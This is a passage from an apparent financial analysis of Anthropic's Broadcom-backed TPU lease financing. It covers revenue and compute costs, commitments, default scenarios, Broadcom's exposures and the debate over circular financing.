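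KSL's report describes such deals as reciprocal spending that worries sceptics on Wall Street. If a supplier finances its own sales, those sales are weaker evidence that customers can afford the product. Anthropic had not used any of the notes at the last reported date, so in their case the concern is still about the future. It applies more strongly to the June vehicle, because Broadcom has already sold racks to an SPV that needed Broadcom's guarantee to borrow cheaply.

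Broadcom may have had other reasons that it has not discussed. A large order from Anthropic makes Broadcom less dependent on Google, which now has a second TPU supplier. The right to convert notes into shares could also be very valuable. At the IPO price, Anthropic is worth about four times its latest valuation as of 31 March.

### Does Anthropic still need the loan?

After the IPO, Anthropic can probably pay its first years of TPU rent in cash. Its share of the proceeds, about $79 billion, is more than three times the $25 billion average annual rent under the lease commitment. With the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found, the total is about $210 billion, or $236 billion if the private placement went ahead in full. Anthropic will have spent some of that since, and it has many other bills.

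Investors expected computing to be one of the main uses of the IPO money. The people who spoke to Reuters in early November linked Anthropic's need for capital to its quarterly losses and its large commitments to partners in the AI build-out. Anthropic can use the cash to pay any of those partners, including ones that would never accept a note, and to cover power equipment and salaries.

Using the notes while holding so much cash would be expensive. If Anthropic paid one quarter's rent of $6.3 billion with a note and repaid it a year later, it would owe about $590 million in interest. Investing the $6.3 billion safely for that year at an assumed 4% would earn about $250 million, so the delay would cost Anthropic about $340 million. Anthropic would have little reason to do this unless it expected to need the cash soon for something more urgent.

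It still makes sense to keep the facility open, because the only known cost of leaving it unused is the cash in the restricted account. Selling more stock may also be difficult for a while, because a newly listed company usually promises its banks not to issue more shares for several months, often six. If Anthropic made the usual promise, it could not easily sell more shares before about May 2027, around when rent on the 2027 TPUs should begin. A large unexpected bill in those months is the most plausible reason for it to issue a note early.

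The listing has also made the notes more attractive to hold. Before the IPO, a lender that converted its notes would have received shares in a private company, which are hard to value and sell. The shares now have a daily market price, and the lender can sell them on the Nasdaq, subject to any restrictions in the contract. Broadcom should therefore find it easier to bring in a financing partner, although Anthropic now has less need for one.

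## Can Anthropic afford the leases, and who loses if it cannot?

Anthropic can pay for the TPU leases out of its current revenue, but it needs fast growth to pay for its other commitments. The $125.2 billion lease commitment comes to about $25 billion a year, or 37% of annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2026. Its commitments to all suppliers average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, far more than its current revenue. If revenue stopped growing, its cash would last until about the middle of 2030. If Anthropic then defaulted, Broadcom and the lenders it does not support could both lose tens of billions of dollars.

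### Revenue, costs and cash

The latest quarterly figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 2 November. The third-quarter results are unaudited.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | +47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | About $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | +77% |
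| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% | – |
| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion | +65% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss | – |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | – |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue that quarter by about $600 million.

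The operating loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin excludes this charge and stock-based pay. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, mostly from another non-cash charge on convertible notes it had issued to other investors.

The rise in compute costs matters more for the leases. According to Rijo, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its compute under short-term contracts, which the company said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72. The short-term contracts make up half the compute bill, and they would have to cost about a third less to bring compute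 back to 48% of revenue. Anthropic expects to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity as its leased sites open, so construction delays would keep it on the expensive contracts for longer.

Over a longer period, the ratio of compute costs to revenue has fallen, from about 200% in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic attributed this to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Those same fixed costs would push the ratio back up if revenue growth fell behind.

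Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that on 30 September the company held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and had $14.8 billion of unused bank credit. The IPO added about $79 billion before fees, bringing cash and investments to roughly $211 billion. Nearly all of this came from investors. In June, PitchBook noted that Anthropic had not generated positive cumulative free cash flow.

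### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it, while most of its customers can stop buying at short notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which would cover 15% of what it owes suppliers over the 12 months from October.

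The three largest cloud deals are particularly firm. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can cancel only the parts of the Microsoft deal covering capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. Sean calculates that the three minimums together average about $34 billion a year.

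Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Anthropic also depends less on a few customers than its suppliers depend on Anthropic. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. According to Rijo, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This growth is good evidence of demand, but customers on usage-based contracts could also cut their spending quickly.

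### Commitments by period

Anthropic's total commitments rose in November, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company divided them into three periods. The yearly averages below assume an even spread within each period.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
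| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The total covers purchases and leases, so it should already include the $125.2 billion for TPUs. If so, the TPU lease is about 14% of what Anthropic has promised to pay, and its ability to pay the rent depends mainly on its other commitments.

Anthropic left some expected spending out of the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts the omitted spending at $150 billion to $175 billion, most of which appears to be for extra TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031. Including it brings the total to more than $1 trillion.

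### The TPU lease compared with revenue

The $125.2 billion lease runs for five years, and most of the rent should start in 2027. Parekh reports that Anthropic projects 2028 revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion. The 2027 figure in the table is an interpolation that assumes revenue grows at a steady rate from the third quarter of 2026 to the middle of that projection.

| Measure of revenue | Revenue per year | $25 billion of rent as a share |
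|---|---|---|
| Annualised rate at the end of 2025 | $9 billion | 278% |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $68 billion | 37% |
| 2027, interpolated | About $110 billion | 23% |
| 2028, Anthropic's projection | $190–200 billion | 13% |

The actual rent may be higher, because the $125.2 billion reportedly excludes interest. If the interest rate were 8%, five equal yearly payments would be about $31 billion each. That is 46% of annual revenue at the third-quarter pace and 16% of projected 2028 revenue.

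At the end of 2025, the rent would have been nearly three times Anthropic's revenue. It looks manageable less than a year later only because revenue has grown so much. Broadcom's offer to postpone up to $42 billion of rent was therefore worth much more to Anthropic in March, when the note facility took effect, than it is now.

A single site can look extremely profitable. Parekh's figures for River Bend are $1.3 billion of revenue and $200 million of chip rent a month, which imply a gross margin of about 85%. The Information wrote that every server Anthropic switches on sooner "could be wildly profitable".

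The estimate assumes that every chip serves customers. Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training models in 2026 as on running them for customers, so at most a third of its compute was earning money directly. If only a third of River Bend served customers, it would bring in about $430 million a month, and chip rent would take 46% of that. This is close to Anthropic's company-wide ratio in the second quarter, so the high margin on each server is consistent with the low margin for the whole company.

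### How much growth the plan needs

Anthropic needs revenue to grow by about 15% a quarter, or 75% a year, to cover its compute payments. In the third quarter, it spent 58% of its revenue on compute and had an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue, which left 27% for all other costs. If those costs stay at 27%, Anthropic can spend up to 73% of its revenue on compute. It would then need about $97 billion of revenue between October 2026 and September 2027 to cover the $70.7 billion due in that time. Growth of 15% a quarter would produce about $98 billion, and the same pace would take revenue to the 2028 projection.

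From October 2027, Anthropic would need about $160 billion a year in revenue to break even on this measure. Its 2028 revenue could fall nearly a fifth short of the projection before the company started using up its cash. Taking the extra TPU capacity would add roughly $34 billion a year in costs from 2028 and raise the break-even level to about $207 billion, leaving no room for a shortfall.

Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, well above 15%, but growth must have slowed during the quarter. Revenue was already running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, and the whole quarter came to only $68 billion at an annual rate. If the July figure was that month's revenue multiplied by 12, revenue grew at a quarterly rate of about 13% for the rest of the quarter. If it was the rate on the last day of July, the quarterly growth rate was closer to 29%. Anthropic may therefore have had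 much less room for a slowdown in September than the 47% figure suggests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned its compute purchases around a case near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, meaning that it expected to do better about nine times out of ten. That plan could still leave the company unprepared if growth stopped. Amodei said that buying too little compute would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. Anthropic has signed most of its large deals since then. In the prospectus, it warned that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expected its growth rate to fall.

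### If growth stalls

The table starts with $211 billion of cash and investments. It assumes other costs remain at 27% of revenue in the growth case and about $18 billion a year in the other two. It excludes tax, interest and any new borrowing or share sales.

| Case | Yearly revenue from October 2027 | Cash gained or lost by September 2027 | Cash gained or lost per year after that | Cash runs out |
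|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 15% a quarter, then stays at the 2028 projection | $195 billion | About zero | +$25 billion | No |
| Revenue stays at the third-quarter pace | $68 billion | –$21 billion | –$68 billion | Mid-2030 |
| Revenue falls by a third immediately | $45 billion | –$44 billion | –$90 billion | Mid-2029 |

If growth stopped, Anthropic would fall about $30 billion short by the end of 2030. The $42 billion note facility could fill the gap if enough of the remaining rent was owed to Broadcom. The suppliers' planned $26 billion share purchase would fill most of it. After 2030, Anthropic could afford the average payments even with revenue of $68 billion, though payments in the early 2030s will probably be above average. A stall would wipe out most of the money investors have put in, but it would not necessarily cause a default.

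A fall in revenue is much more dangerous. A price war could cause one even if customers used Claude as much as before. Anthropic would also struggle to raise more money then, since lenders and investors would see the same figures.

Anthropic could save some money by ending contracts early. Leaving the Colossus contract would save $15 billion a year, based on the monthly price in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic could also try to rent out spare capacity, but in an industry-wide slump other companies would have spare chips too.

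### Does the rent add pressure to release models?

Fixed payments may make it harder for Anthropic to hold back a new model that it considers risky. This is an inference from two separate disclosures. The company has to pay for its compute even if it delays a product. It also told investors, according to Rijo, that its future models "may imminently" show what its Responsible Scaling Policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching this point would trigger additional safety rules under the policy, which Anthropic sets for itself.

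If a delayed release stopped revenue growth for one quarter and growth then resumed at 15%, Anthropic would lose about $13 billion of revenue over the year to September 2027. It has enough cash to cover that shortfall, but covering one would be harder from late 2027, when its payments rise. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, so its directors can legally delay a model even if that reduces profit somewhat.

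### What happens in a default

If Anthropic could no longer pay, the losses would reach different parties in stages:

1. **Anthropic's shares fall.** Its shareholders lose money well before it misses any rent, and Anthropic may start to pay Broadcom with notes.
2. **The rent stops.** If Anthropic doesn't make up the missed payments in time, it is in default. A large part of its remaining lease payments may then fall due at once.
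3. **The SPVs look for a new tenant or sell the racks.** The less they raise, the more Broadcom and the other lenders lose.
4. **Broadcom pays its support.** It covers the part of the shortfall that it promised to cover on each vehicle.
5. **The other lenders take their losses.** In the October vehicle these are Blackstone and any other second-lien lenders. In the June vehicle they are mainly the investors in the junior layer.
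6. **Creditors claim what is left of Anthropic.** The SPVs can normally claim unpaid rent and Broadcom can claim repayment of its notes, alongside cloud companies that are still owed their minimums. Shareholders come last and would probably get nothing.

The timing of the fourth step is uncertain for the October vehicle because the parties have not published the conditions under which Broadcom must pay (황, 2026, *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*). If the SPV has to sell the racks before it can ask Broadcom for money, lenders might wait months.

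Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic defaults when the June vehicle owes $20 billion and the October vehicle owes $50 billion, of which $32 billion is first-lien debt. Suppose also that Anthropic owes Broadcom $10 billion in notes, of which Broadcom recovers 30%.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays in support | Broadcom loses on notes | Broadcom's total loss | Other lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
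| 80% of the debt | $1 billion | $7 billion | $8 billion | $13 billion |
| 40% of the debt | $21 billion | $7 billion | $28 billion | $21 billion |
| Nothing | $49 billion | $7 billion | $56 billion | $21 billion |

The other lenders lose more than Broadcom if the racks keep most of their value. But once those lenders have lost everything that Broadcom did not promise to cover, Broadcom alone bears the loss from any further fall in the price of the racks. Broadcom's largest risk is therefore that Anthropic and the market for AI chips fail at the same time.

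### Broadcom's maximum exposures

| Exposure | Maximum | When Broadcom would lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Lease backstop for the June vehicle | About $29 billion | Anthropic stops paying rent and the racks sell for too little |
| Residual value support for the October vehicle | About $43.5 billion | The hardware raises too little to repay the first-lien debt |
| Note facility | Up to $42 billion | Anthropic issues notes and can't repay them |

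The three exposures total $114.5 billion, a little over two years of Broadcom's free cash flow at the rate of its August quarter. Broadcom would lose that much if all three reached their limits together, the racks were worthless and Anthropic repaid none of the notes. The total excludes Broadcom's lost sales, interest on the notes and any fall in the value of the Anthropic shares it agreed to buy.

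Broadcom's expected loss also depends on how likely a default is and how much Broadcom would recover. With a 10% chance of the default in the middle row above, the expected loss would be $2.8 billion. The exposures are unlikely to peak together, because the June leases start earlier and, as far as is known, Anthropic has not yet issued any notes.

Broadcom still can't treat the three promises as separate risks that partly cancel out, since they all depend on Anthropic. Anthropic would be most likely to fail when weak demand for AI had also lowered the resale price of the racks.

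### The charge of circular financing

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier's money helps its customer buy from it. Broadcom's arrangements fit this description well, and they can lead to more of the same, because each sale to an SPV raises Broadcom's revenue and makes its next guarantee look safer. If Anthropic fails, Broadcom loses orders just as its guarantees fall due, and lenders may then refuse to finance chips for Broadcom's other customers.

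Telecoms equipment makers, including Lucent, lent heavily to their customers around 2000. Many of those customers then failed, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the orders. Their earlier sales had overstated how much equipment the market could pay for.

Anthropic's other suppliers add to the concern because, as Zinner points out, some of the companies it pays for compute are also its shareholders and lenders. This overlap is the background to the "concentrated bet" that Leitao of Rothschild & Co described in KSL's report. Moody's warning about several deals in a short period already applies, since Broadcom announced two within five months.

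The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that trouble in AI could spread through the wider financial system. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Bank's description of AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank put the potential exposure of six large cloud companies at just over $4 trillion, including debts, leases and guarantees, and stressed that this was not a loss. Broadcom and Anthropic are not among the six, so the total leaves out Broadcom's guarantees.

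AI companies are also becoming a larger part of the bond market. The Bank of England expected the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. An investor who owns some of these bonds and also lends to a Broadcom vehicle could lose money on both in the same slump.

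### The reply: paying customers and outside lenders

Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter, $7.1 billion more than it spent on compute. None of that money came from the note facility, which provides no cash. The arrangement is therefore not fully circular, since that would require a supplier's money to come back to it with no outside customer paying anything. So far, customer demand looks strong enough to justify a large amount of compute.

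This does not show whether demand will justify the amount of compute Anthropic has ordered for 2028. Some of Anthropic's revenue also depends on its suppliers. Parekh names Microsoft as one of Anthropic's large customers, and Microsoft also sells Anthropic compute and owns shares in it.

Defenders can also point out that outside lenders have examined the deals and put their own money at risk. About $25.5 billion of the debt in the two vehicles has no support from Broadcom. The rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). That rating suggests Anthropic has a meaningful chance of default but is not close to failure. But KBRA relied on selected company data, so its rating is weaker evidence than if it had full access to Anthropic's accounts.

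The argument about lenders is weaker than the one about customers. Broadcom supports about 74% of the debt, so most lenders mainly had to decide whether Broadcom could pay. Only those without its support had to judge whether Anthropic could pay and how much the racks would resell for. Nvidia announced a different approach in August 2026. According to 황, it plans to raise more than $500 billion over the long term from six financial firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, which are meant to assess the hardware's value themselves. If they lend without a guarantee from Nvidia, their decisions will be a much better test of whether AI hardware can pay for itself.

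### Evidence that would settle the dispute

| Evidence | Would support the charge | Would support the reply |
|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic pays Broadcom's rent | Mostly with notes | In cash |
| Broadcom's cash receipts | Fall behind its reported revenue | Keep up with it |
| Terms of the next chip vehicle | Lenders want Broadcom to cover more of the debt | Lenders accept less support, or none |
| Anthropic's compute costs | Stay near 58% of revenue after the short-term contracts end | Fall back towards 48% |
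| Source of Anthropic's revenue growth | Suppliers and investors | Unrelated businesses |

The evidence so far is mixed. Broadcom backed a smaller share of the debt in October than in June, which supports the reply, although the October lenders reportedly charged higher interest rates. Spending on compute rose as a share of Anthropic's revenue, which supports the charge, but the expensive short-term contracts may explain most of the increase.

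The clearest test of whether Anthropic can afford the leases will probably be how it pays Broadcom's rent. If it pays in cash in 2027 and 2028 while its revenue covers its other bills, Anthropic's customers will be paying for the chips. If it uses the notes because it is short of cash, Broadcom will be financing its own sales.
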